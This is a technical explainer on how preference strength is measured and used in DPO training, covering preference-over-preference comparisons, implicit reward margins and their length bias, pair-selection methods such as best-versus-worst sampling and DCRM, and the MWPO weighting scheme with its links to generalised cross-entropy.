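People and judges may find it easier to compare the strength of two preferences than to score the strength of one. *ResponseRank* describes DistQ, a method in which a user first picks the easier of two comparisons and then judges only that one. Chittepu and colleagues use a similar question in DPO-PoP ("preference over preference"), their version of DPO. An annotator sees two preference pairs, which may have different prompts, and marks the one where the chosen response is more clearly better.

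DPO-PoP turns the answer into a training target. If one pair is stronger than another, its reward gap should be at least as large, so the policy's margin on the weaker pair becomes a minimum for its margin on the stronger one:

loss = −log σ(m_strong − m_weak)

The gradient flows only through m_strong. Otherwise the policy could lower the loss by reducing m_weak, even until it preferred that pair's rejected response. For stability, Chittepu and colleagues compute m_weak with a slowly updated copy of the policy and limit the result to between 0 and 10.

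If the stronger pair has a margin of 1 and the weaker pair has a margin of 0.2, the gradient weight is σ(0.2 − 1) = 0.31, close to the 0.27 that plain DPO gives the stronger pair. If the weaker pair's margin is 2 instead, the policy has the two pairs in the wrong order, and the weight rises to 0.73.

#### How the comparisons are chosen

A dataset of 60,000 pairs allows about 1.8 billion comparisons between pairs. Chittepu and colleagues used twice as many comparisons as pairs (120,000 for UltraFeedback) and tried two ways of choosing them. Iterative sampling matches every pair with two weaker ones, so every pair gets the same number of updates. Random sampling draws two pairs at a time and trains on the stronger one.

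Random sampling therefore also reweights the data. Each pair appears in four comparisons on average. The strongest pair wins all of its comparisons and gets about four updates, a pair in the middle gets two, and the weakest gets none. (The real numbers differ somewhat, because the researchers left out comparisons where the two gaps were less than one rating point apart.)

#### What the method achieved

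In their main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues used UltraFeedback's existing scores, rather than annotators, to determine which of two preferences was stronger, then discarded the scores. One baseline kept the scores and used each pair's score difference as its required margin. In a further test on 5,000 pairs, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly.

| | Plain DPO | Score difference as margin | DPO-PoP, random | DPO-PoP, iterative |
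|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate, Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7% | 12.4% | 14.2% | 12.3% |
| Length-controlled win rate, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.4% | 11.2% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| Length-controlled win rate, Llama-3.2-3B, GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons | 8.9% | 11.8% | 12.4% | – |
| Accuracy on held-out labels, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.2% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 80.0% |

Iterative sampling gave the best accuracy on held-out labels, but random sampling gave the best answers. Chittepu and colleagues found that the extra accuracy came from weak pairs. They suggest that the policy overfitted to noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

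Their noise test casts further doubt on that accuracy. They flipped 10%, 30% and 50% of the answers about which preference was stronger. The accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly as noise increased, even though the answers carry no information at 50%, so knowledge of preference strength is unlikely to have produced it. The correlation between the policy's margins and the score differences and the win rates both fell, so the answers were useful for those.

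Training time is a more serious problem for the comparison with plain DPO. Drawing twice as many comparisons as pairs doubles the number of training examples, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. In a smaller experiment, they varied the number of comparisons drawn from 7,500 pairs and measured how often a reward model, UltraRM, scored the result higher than plain DPO. With one comparison per pair, which matches the baselines' number of examples, random sampling won 57% of the time and the score-difference baseline 60%. With two comparisons per pair, random sampling won 71%. Much of the advantage may therefore come from longer training, and baselines trained for equally long would have shown whether it does.

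The test with GPT-4.1-mini is the most realistic but provides the least evidence, with only one result per method. DPO-PoP beat the score-difference baseline by 0.6 points. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks responses correctly, plain DPO did slightly better (73.9 against 73.5). The comparisons seem to have been about as informative as the existing scores. This makes them useful to someone whose dataset has no scores, but less so to someone who could score it with a reward model.

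### The implicit reward margin

The remaining measure is the margin m, which DPO already computes at every step, so it requires no extra computation and no rater, judge or reward model. Xu and colleagues use it in MWPO, on the assumption that the policy has learned enough at each point in training for its margin to separate strong preferences from weak ones. They say this ability starts from the model's prior knowledge and strengthens during training.

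The starting model's knowledge of good answers is reflected equally in the probabilities of the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in the margin m. Before any learning has happened, m is zero for every pair and cannot distinguish a strong preference from an arbitrary one. Prior knowledge can still affect how quickly the policy learns from later pairs.

The margin tends to grow during training. A weak pair that appears late can therefore have a larger margin than a strong pair that appeared early, just because of how the data was shuffled. Scoring the whole dataset with one saved copy of the policy solves this, but requires another pass over the data. Standardising the margins within each batch also removes the drift.

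Neither remedy addresses a deeper fault. The policy learned its margins from the same labels whose strength they are supposed to measure. If the policy has memorised a flipped label, the margin is large and positive, and the pair looks like a strong preference. The risk is greatest from the second pass through the data onwards, when the policy has already trained on the pair itself. On the first pass it has still trained on similar pairs, so any bias that runs through the labels is already in the margin. The perfect agreement in the HelpSteer3 audit is an extreme case of the same circularity, because the annotations were checked against themselves.

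#### How well the margin matches outside scores

Chittepu and colleagues measured how closely the margins of ordinary DPO policies followed the score differences in UltraFeedback's test set. The correlation was 0.29 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B. A correlation of 0.29 means a linear relationship accounts for about 9% of the variation. When the 3B model had trained on only 5,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.12.

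GPT-4's scores are also noisy, which lowers any correlation with them. But even if half the variation in the score differences were random noise, a correlation of 0.29 would correspond to only about 0.42 with the noise-free differences. Policies trained with the score differences as margins did not do much better, at 0.34 and 0.38. The margin contains some information about preference strength, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular pair is weak.

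#### How length changes the margin

The implicit reward of a response is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

implicit reward = β × sum over tokens of log[π(token) / π₀(token)]

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. A longer response has more terms in the sum. Suppose training has raised every token of both responses by 0.05 in log-ratio, with β = 0.1, and the chosen response is 150 tokens longer.

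| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 350 | 200 |
| Log-ratio per token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Sum of log-ratios | 17.5 | 10 |
| Implicit reward | 1.75 | 1.0 |

The margin is m = 0.75, so the policy gives the label a probability of 68%, even though it scores the two responses equally per token. If the chosen response were 150 tokens shorter than the rejected one, m would be −0.75 and the probability would be 32%.

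Xu and colleagues describe this effect as a bias towards longer responses, but its direction depends on the sign of the log-ratios. If training had instead lowered the probability of both responses, giving each a log-ratio of −0.05 per token, the longer chosen response would have a margin of −0.75.

Using a trained DPO policy, they plotted the margin against the difference in length (chosen minus rejected). The correlation was positive both for held-out pairs and for pairs from a different distribution. But in an appendix, they found a negative correlation on orca-pairs, a dataset where the chosen response is usually the shorter one.

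When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on orca-pairs, its answers became 44% shorter than the starting model's. Training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped made them 45% longer. If summing over tokens always favoured length, swapping the labels should not have reversed the change so closely. The policy seems more likely to learn whatever length preference is in the labels, which the sum then carries into the margin. Each dataset therefore needs its own plot of margin against length difference to show the direction of the bias.

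Dividing each implicit reward by the response's length removes the effect in the example above, since both responses then score 0.005. But it also dilutes the signal when quality depends on a few tokens. If one wrong digit ruins a 300-token calculation, that digit's log-ratio is divided by 300. DPO also fits the Bradley–Terry model using the undivided rewards, so applying σ to the difference between the divided rewards does not give the probability of the label.

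### Three pairs in two different orders

Changing the measure of preference strength can reverse how the pairs in a dataset rank. The figures below are invented, and they use β = 0.1 and assume that the reward model's gaps are accurate.

- **Pair A** holds two equally sound travel guides, and the chosen one is longer.
- **Pair B** holds two explanations of the same length, and the rejected one has a factual mistake.
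- **Pair C** holds a short correct answer, which is the chosen one, and a long answer that is wrong throughout.

| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: tokens × log-ratio per token | 350 × 0.05 = 17.5 | 120 × 0.06 = 7.2 | 100 × 0.10 = 10 |
| Rejected: tokens × log-ratio per token | 200 × 0.05 = 10 | 120 × 0.02 = 2.4 | 300 × 0.04 = 12 |
| Implicit reward margin m | 0.75 | 0.48 | −0.20 |
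| Probability of the label, σ(m) | 68% | 62% | 45% |
| Reward model's gap | 0.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Probability of the label, σ(gap) | 52% | 82% | 95% |

The reward model's gap ranks C as the strongest preference and A as the weakest, while the implicit reward margin ranks them the other way round. In pair C, the policy has raised the log-probability of each token in the correct answer by more than twice as much as that of each token in the wrong one, but the implicit margin is still small because it sums over tokens and the wrong answer has three times as many.

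Dropping the weakest of the three pairs would remove pair A, which is nearly a coin toss, under one measure, and pair C, which has the most reliable label, under the other. Treating a negative margin as a sign of a flipped label, and swapping the answers to correct it, would train the policy to prefer the wrong answer in pair C.

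## Choosing or building pairs with a clearer difference

Anyone who can generate new responses can avoid many weak pairs before training. One option is to sample many responses to each prompt and pair two whose scores differ widely. Another is to produce the two responses in different ways, so that one is usually better. Neither method changes the DPO loss function.

### The best and worst of several samples

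*Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional way to build preference pairs. The starting model answers each prompt five times, and a reward model scores the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected response. If the rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best and worst of five answers differ in reward by 2.3s on average, compared with 1.1s for two random answers.

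Errors in the reward model reduce this advantage but don't remove it. If its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true rewards, labelling two random answers by score would put about 25% of pairs in the wrong order. Using the highest- and lowest-scoring of five answers would reduce this to about 8%. The true reward gap between those two answers would average only 1.6s, because extreme scores are partly due to error.

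In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 23.75%. Training on pairs made from two samples per prompt raised it to 31.86%, and five samples per prompt raised it to 45.23%. The win rate was 46.88% with 20 samples but fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400, even though the policy fitted its training pairs more closely.

### Which scores to pair

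Xiao and colleagues looked for better pairings by sampling 200 responses per prompt and marking seven points in the distribution of the responses' scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations (SD) either side of the mean. The responses nearest these points can be paired in 21 ways. They trained four starting models separately on each pairing, producing 84 policies.

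Pairing +2 SD with −2 SD usually gave the best result, with a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A narrow pairing, +2 SD over +1 SD, reached only 34.63%. No pairing made a policy worse than its starting model, so weak pairs in this experiment wasted much of the training but did no net harm.

A partial repeat with 400 samples per prompt shows where the losses occur. The figures are length-controlled win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

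| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: +2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| −2 SD | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| −1 SD | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| +1 SD | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| +2 SD | 28.42% | – |

Widening the gap helps little once it is reasonably wide. When the highest-scoring response was chosen, using a rejected response two standard deviations below the mean, rather than one at the mean, added less than a point.

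Using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one lowered results by 7 to 11 points compared with using the answer at −2 SD. Xiao and colleagues suggest that extreme gaps saturate the DPO loss and lead the policy to overfit to outliers. But their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the loss, which actually contains only the policy's implicit rewards, so saturation would begin only after the policy had learned very large margins. A simpler explanation may be that the worst of several hundred answers is broken in ways the policy rarely repeats, so learning to avoid it changes little.

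Sampling 200 responses for each of UltraFeedback's roughly 60,000 prompts means generating about 12 million responses. Xiao and colleagues propose a rule that also works with fewer samples. It uses the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. The lowest of five is on average about 1.2 SD below the mean instead of 2, but judging by the table, this seems to matter little. Under this rule, win rates mostly kept rising as the number of samples increased to 200.

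The gain from using 400 samples instead of five depends on the five-sample baseline. Pairing the best-scoring response with one 2 SD below the mean reached 49.1% with 400 samples. That was nearly 4 points above the researchers' own five-sample run, but less than 1 point above the 48.2% that an earlier paper reported for DPO with five samples. On a limited budget, going from two samples to five helps far more than going from five to 400.

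### A large gap with fewer other differences

Two responses with a large reward gap can also differ in tone, layout and other features unrelated to quality, and DPO can learn those differences too. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose the distance-calibrated reward margin, which compares the reward gap with the total amount of difference:

DCRM = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

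The edit distance is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model gives the two responses.

Suppose one pair has a reward gap of 2, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 40. Its DCRM is 0.381 / 441 = 0.0009. A second pair with a gap of 1, an edit distance of 100 and a log-probability difference of 20 has a DCRM of 0.231 / 121 = 0.0019. The second pair ranks higher, although its gap is half as large.

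Huang and Goyal built datasets from UltraFeedback prompts and found that average DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in length-controlled win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward gap alone. They then used DCRM to choose pairs through best-of-N² pairing, which takes N responses from each of two models, or N from one model, and selects the pair with the highest DCRM.

| Source of the responses | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | After | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct: before | After |
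|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | 22.36% | 22.41% | 22.80% | 24.77% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.49% | 17.42% | 19.43% | 21.73% |
| Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.13% | 16.82% | 20.01% | 24.53% |

The figures are length-controlled win rates. In the first two rows, "Before" means best-against-worst pairing. In the last row, it means a single response from each model, labelled by a reward model, so part of the improvement there comes from having more responses to choose from.

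The formula's benefit comes mostly from the reward gap. When Huang and Goyal removed it, Llama-2's win rate on its own responses fell from 22.41% to 14.81%. Removing the edit distance instead raised the win rate to 24.04%, although the other three benchmark scores fell.

Preferring pairs with similar wording could also increase the risk of likelihood displacement, in which both responses lose probability. The responses in the selected pairs still differed considerably, with average edit distances of 339 to 458 tokens. Displacement would be a greater concern for a user who applied the formula to lightly edited responses.

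### Producing the two responses differently

Sampling many answers wastes compute when most of them are alike. Yang and colleagues' RLCD instead gives a model two contrasting prompts, one that encourages the wanted behaviour and one that encourages its opposite. It labels the answer to the first prompt as preferred, so nobody has to compare two similar answers.

The two responses can instead come from models of different strength. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when it can already write one as good as the better of the two. They tested this on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly released model trained with supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. A small model wrote every chosen response, and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one.

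| DPO training data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | 63.0 |

The original data used responses from models with up to 72 billion parameters and GPT-4o ratings that cost about $10,000. The 3B model scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the starting policy. When training started from OLMo-2-7B-SFT instead, the small-model pairs again matched the original data (55.0 against 54.8).

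Model size was a good substitute for a rater in this case. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average, 62.9.

#### Why the difference can be enough

A controlled experiment by Geng and colleagues shows the effect. They measured a response's quality by its number of bold section headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

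| Training | Headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation pulled the model towards three headings. DPO taught it that more headings are better, and the model used far more headings than any example in the data. This is encouraging when the responses consistently differ in quality, but a problem when they differ in style, which DPO can exaggerate just as strongly.

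Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the claim for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers points in a useful direction on average, even if both are weaker than the student, and in high dimensions their mistakes rarely line up with the student's. The proof holds even if some pairs are wrongly ordered, but it uses a loss without DPO's gradient weight, and that weight can amplify flipped labels.

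#### When a stronger model is not enough

Huang and Goyal got much worse results from a similar design, in which Gemma-2-9B always supplied the chosen response and Mistral-7B the rejected one. The trained policies did worse than their starting models on six of eight measures. When a reward model labelled the same responses instead, the policies improved on all eight.

Their fixed labels were probably less reliable than those of Geng and colleagues, since the reward model scored Gemma's response higher in only about 70% of pairs. The two models also come from different families and write differently. Gemma's responses contained more emojis, for example, and this showed in the trained policies' answers. Two models from the same family should differ less in style. In either case, checking a few hundred labels with an independent judge is an easy precaution.

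The average gap also affects performance. Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average rating gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off, much as it did in the Sweet Spot experiments.

Training on pairs of responses from the 72B model and either the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse. The log-probabilities of both responses fell during these two runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because DPO then lowers the probability of good behaviour.

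### Methods that appear to prefer small gaps

Wide gaps also helped in image generation. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* generated four images per prompt, scored them, and found that DPO learned fastest from the pair with the largest score gap and slowest from the pair with the smallest. Some work on language models recommends small gaps instead, although "gap" does not always refer to the same quantity.

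Qi and colleagues keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margin. They compute the margin using a separate Llama 3 model, already trained with DPO, and its reference model. They rank pairs by the signed margin, so pairs in which the rejected response has a higher implicit reward than the chosen one come first.

| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
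| SHP | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
| Skywork | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

These are length-controlled win rates for Tülu-3-8B-SFT after DPO. Across these and the raw win rates, the selected pairs beat the full dataset in seven of eight comparisons. The random tenth also matched or came close to the full dataset, so it is a fairer baseline, and the selected pairs beat it by about one point.

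The results for reward models were weaker. Training on the selected pairs gave a better overall score than training on the full dataset for only one of the four datasets. On SHP, a large dataset of human preferences, cutting the selection from 10% to 5% reduced reward-model accuracy from 70.6% to 62.8%. The smaller selection still contained about 19,000 pairs, so having too little data is unlikely to explain all of the drop. Flipped labels may be concentrated among the pairs with the most negative margins.

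In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) work on mathematical reasoning. Their second training phase compares attempts that use the same solution strategy, often an original attempt and a corrected one. An AI judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1. They say that this phase prioritises score gaps below 0.15, but it includes weak pairs without favouring them. The stated mix is 45% strong pairs (gaps of at least 0.30), 30% medium and only 25% weak, and the average gap was 0.244, compared with the 0.15–0.20 that uniform sampling would have given.

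Pang and colleagues found that weak pairs are useful for imitation but not for DPO, and they built a method called MixDPO on this finding. It trains on UltraFeedback pairs in order of rating gap, starting with the widest. It uses DPO at first, then switches to imitating the chosen response once the gap falls below 0.5. They report better results than plain DPO on three benchmarks.

Imitating the chosen responses makes sense only if they are good enough. Geng and colleagues removed UltraFeedback responses written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama 3 models to imitate the remaining chosen responses. This training lowered the models' performance, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly. Someone with weak pairs should therefore compare the chosen responses with the policy's own before switching to imitation.

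### How a large gap and a small margin can both help

A pair's contribution depends on both the reward gap, which indicates how reliable the label is likely to be, and the implicit reward margin, which indicates how much the policy has already learned from that label. Let g be the true reward gap between two responses. Let M be the policy's implicit reward for the better response minus its implicit reward for the worse one, regardless of which response the label prefers.

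Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label is correct with probability σ(g), and the pair then pushes the policy towards the better response with weight σ(−M). With probability σ(−g) the label is flipped, and the push goes the other way with weight σ(M). The average push towards the better response is

σ(g) × σ(−M) − σ(−g) × σ(M) = σ(g) − σ(M)

| Reward gap g | Policy's margin M | Average push |
|---|---|---|
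| 3 | −1 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 |

A pair with a small margin under the policy is valuable when the gap in quality between its responses is large, because the label is reliable and the policy hasn't learned it yet. When both the margin and the gap are small, the effects of correct and flipped labels on training almost cancel out.

At the start of DPO, every margin is zero, so the average push is σ(g) − 0.5, where g is the gap. The push rises quickly with the gap and then flattens, from 0.23 at a gap of 1 to 0.45 at 3 and 0.49 at 5. This flattening fits the plateaus in both sets of experiments on wide gaps, but not the drop when the rejected response has the lowest score. The selector of Qi and colleagues has already learned from preferences, so its margins can identify clear pairs that are still difficult. Selecting by margin also picks up weak pairs and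 flipped labels, which an external reward model could help remove first.

#### The same pair can suit one model and not another

Since M depends on the policy, the same pair can be more useful for training one model than another. In Huang and Goyal's experiments, training on the same pairs of Gemma-2-9B responses raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 10.4 points but that of Llama-2-7B-Chat by only 3.3.

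Zhang and colleagues measured this dependence with influence scores. A pair scores highly if a training step that reduces its loss would also reduce the loss on a validation set. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs for two small models, divided them into thirds and continued DPO on each third separately:

- the lowest third increased the loss on held-out pairs and pushed the average margin below zero
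- the middle third steadily improved both
- the highest third improved both at first, but the loss later rose while the average margin kept growing, a sign of overfitting to a narrow set of pairs

Zhang and colleagues also found that influence rises with the implicit margin (a correlation of 0.67 for Llama-3.2-1B). Pairs with the smallest margins would then tend to fall in the harmful third, which conflicts with Qi and colleagues' rule of keeping only those pairs. Zhang and colleagues take the margin from the policy being trained, while Qi and colleagues take it from a separate model. This difference may explain some of the disagreement, but the two papers don't provide enough evidence to tell. Until someone tests both rules on the same policy and data, discarding all but the pairs with the smallest margins looks risky.

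Computing influence exactly took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang and colleagues therefore combine two measures that took about five minutes to compute: the implicit margin, and the difference between a pair's loss under the policy and its loss under a copy trained on validation data. Across several model families, training on the 50–64% of the data selected this way raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it. The scores apply only to the model that produced them, so a new policy needs a new selection. Weighting, by contrast, keeps every pair and can adjust as the policy learns.

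## Weighting pairs by the implicit reward margin

Xu and colleagues' method, MWPO (multi-weight preference strength and length optimisation), multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the policy's margin m and on the lengths of the two responses. The main effect of the formula is to reduce the influence of pairs whose label contradicts the policy. Weak pairs still have more influence than clear ones, although Xu and colleagues say that the method gives pairs with a stronger preference more impact on the model's parameters.

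### How MWPO computes a weight

MWPO processes each pair in five steps:

1. Compute the implicit reward margin m, as plain DPO does.
2. Take σ(m), the policy's probability for the label, as the strength weight.
3. Take σ(0.01 × (rejected length − chosen length)) as the length weight, with lengths in tokens.
4. Combine them as a geometric mixture, w = (strength weight)^α × (length weight)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1.
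5. Multiply the pair's DPO loss, −log σ(m), by w. Backpropagation treats w as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

Xu and colleagues include the length weight because a longer chosen response tends to have a larger margin in most of these datasets, regardless of quality. They fixed the factor at 0.01 because most length differences in their data lie between −500 and 500 tokens, which puts the input to σ between −5 and 5. They tried 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for α.

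The pair in the earlier example had a margin of 0.8. With α = 0.6, its weight depends heavily on which response is longer.

| | Chosen response 150 tokens longer | Chosen response 150 tokens shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Strength weight | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Length weight | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Combined weight w | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Gradient weight in plain DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gradient weight in MWPO | 0.13 | 0.23 |

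Raising α increases the effect of the strength weight and reduces that of the length weight, because the two exponents add up to 1. Xu and colleagues chose this sum for simplicity and point out that it isn't required, so the exponents could be tuned separately.

### What the weight does to the gradient

Since w is a constant in backpropagation, it simply multiplies plain DPO's gradient weight. Leaving length aside, this gives

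gradient weight = σ(m)^α × σ(−m)

The first factor rises with m and the second falls. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives α × σ(−m) = σ(m). Since σ(m) / σ(−m) = e^m, the peak is at

m = ln α

| Margin m | α = 0 (plain DPO) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

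The weighting hardly changes the influence of clear pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. Nearly all of the change is at negative margins. At m = −4, a pair keeps about an eighth of its plain DPO weight if α = 0.5, and about a fiftieth if α = 1.

Pairs with margins near zero still have more influence than clear ones. Under plain DPO, a pair at m = 0 counts 4.2 times as much as a pair at m = 2. This ratio drops to 3.2 at α = 0.5 and 2.4 at α = 1. The ratio can't fall much further, because the strength weight at most doubles between m = 0 and a very large margin, while σ(−m) shrinks towards zero. Moving the peak influence to m = 2 would require α = e² (about 7.4), far outside MWPO's range.

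In their gradient analysis, Xu and colleagues describe this shape as a single peak at a negative margin, and they recommend updating cautiously when a label strongly contradicts what the policy has learned. This is a reasonable way to handle flipped labels on clear pairs, but it does little about weak pairs.

At the first update, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same strength weight, 0.5^α, and only the length weight differs between pairs. The shared factor acts like a lower learning rate, but Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels it.

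The weighting also narrows the advantage that flipped labels have in plain DPO. Suppose the policy prefers the better of two responses by a margin M. A flipped label then has more influence than a correct one by a factor of

e^((1−α)M)

At M = 2, this factor is 7.4 in plain DPO, 2.2 at α = 0.6 and 1 at α = 1. Within MWPO's range, a flipped label therefore always has at least as much influence as a correct label on the same two responses.

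### The same gradient from a known loss

MWPO's strength weight produces exactly the gradient of an ordinary loss function:

loss = (1 − σ(m)^α) / α

The derivative of this loss with respect to m is −σ(m)^(α−1) × σ(m) × σ(−m), which simplifies to −σ(m)^α × σ(−m). Xu and colleagues do not make this connection; it is derived here from their formula. The loss is generalised cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) for image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. It becomes −log σ(m), the DPO loss, as α approaches 0, and 1 − σ(m) at α = 1.

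Because of this identity, the generalised cross-entropy is a better quantity to plot during training than the weighted loss, −σ(m)^α × log σ(m). An implementation that follows MWPO's formula would normally log the weighted loss, but its updates don't minimise it. At α = 1, the weighted loss is highest at σ(m) = 0.37 and falls towards zero on both sides, so a pair that the policy ranks badly wrong can have a low logged loss.

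Zhang and Sabuncu also provide theory that MWPO lacks. They consider labels that are wrong at random, at the same rate for every example (below one half when there are two options). Minimising their loss on such labels gives a solution whose loss on clean labels is within a certain bound of the lowest possible. The bound shrinks as α rises and is zero at α = 1. Weak pairs break the assumption of a constant rate, because their labels are wrong more often than those of clear pairs.

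A high α slows training. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, Zhang and Sabuncu's classifier reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data with α = 1, whereas ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. An untrained classifier gives the correct category a probability of about 0.01, so the extra factor makes its first updates about a hundred times smaller. The slowdown should be milder in DPO, where the label starts with a probability of 0.5 and the factor only halves the first updates.

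Zhang and Sabuncu went further with a truncated version, which ignores an example when the model gives its label a probability at or below a threshold. Their threshold of 0.5 would not work in DPO because every pair starts at exactly 0.5. The first update would ignore every pair, so training would never begin.

At α = 1, the loss is symmetric because the losses for a label and its opposite always add up to 1. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies symmetric losses for preference data. It also classifies the loss of an earlier method, Robust Preference Optimization (ROPO), as symmetric. ROPO's loss is also based on σ.

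### Where the margin settles

Plain DPO learns the true reward gap if the Bradley–Terry model holds and each pair has many labels, but MWPO's strength weight changes this result. The following derivation is new, not a published finding about MWPO.

Suppose a share q of raters prefers response A to response B. Let d = log(q / (1 − q)), which is the true gap under the Bradley–Terry model, and let M be the policy's margin of A over B. Labels for A push M up and labels for B push it down, so M stops moving when

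q × σ(M)^α × σ(−M) = (1 − q) × σ(−M)^α × σ(M)

Rearranging gives e^d = e^((1−α)M), and therefore

M = d / (1 − α)

The policy learns a margin larger than the true gap. With α = 0.6, it is two and a half times as large.

| Share of raters who prefer A | Learned at α = 0 | At α = 0.4 | At α = 0.6 | At α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 66% | 73% | 88% |
| 75% | 75% | 86% | 94% | 99.6% |

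At α = 1, the margin has no finite equilibrium unless the raters are evenly split, so training pushes the policy to favour a response preferred by a small majority as strongly as one preferred by every rater.

A general formula in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) confirms the result. With any positive weights, the best margin M is d plus the logarithm of the ratio of the weight of a label for A to that of a label for B. In MWPO that logarithm is αM, so M = d + αM, which again gives M = d / (1 − α).

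The length weight adds a second shift. If A is L tokens longer than B, the same calculation gives

M = d / (1 − α) − 0.01 × L

With α = 0.6, a 60% majority for A supports a margin of 1.01. If A is more than about 100 tokens longer, the length term outweighs this margin and the policy learns to prefer B. The length weight can therefore override a weak preference for a longer answer, even when raters valued the extra length.

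These results apply to a policy trained on many labels for each pair of responses. With one label per pair, the inflation matters only to the extent that the policy averages over similar pairs.

#### When inflated margins help

Margins above the true gap can help when something other than weak preferences has corrupted the labels. Suppose 95% of careful raters would prefer A, but a processing error swaps 20% of all labels at random. Only 77% of the recorded labels then favour A. Plain DPO learns a margin of 1.2 instead of the correct 2.9, which an α of about 0.59 would restore.

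But no single α is right for every pair. If 60% of careful raters prefer A, the same error leaves 56% of labels in A's favour, and correcting for it takes an α of about 0.41. If the labels are uncorrupted, the correct α is zero. When labels are uncertain because the responses are similar, the inflation makes the policy too confident.

### The argument from Jensen's inequality

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for favouring pairs with large margins. They suppose that a rater sees the true reward difference plus some random noise. The learned differences then have to satisfy

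average of σ(learned difference) = average of σ(true difference + noise)

Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function never exceeds the function's value at the average input. Xu and colleagues apply it to σ, which they describe as concave, and conclude that noise lowers the right-hand side, so the learned differences must be smaller than the true ones. They argue that noise affects pairs with a large true difference less, because σ is less sensitive to noise there.

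But σ is concave only above zero. Below zero it is convex, and the inequality points the other way. Suppose the noise is +2 or −2 with equal probability:

| True difference | σ without noise | Average σ with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Symmetric noise pulls the probability towards 0.5 from either side. The conclusion that noise shrinks the learned differences therefore holds in this case, although the proof as written does not establish it.

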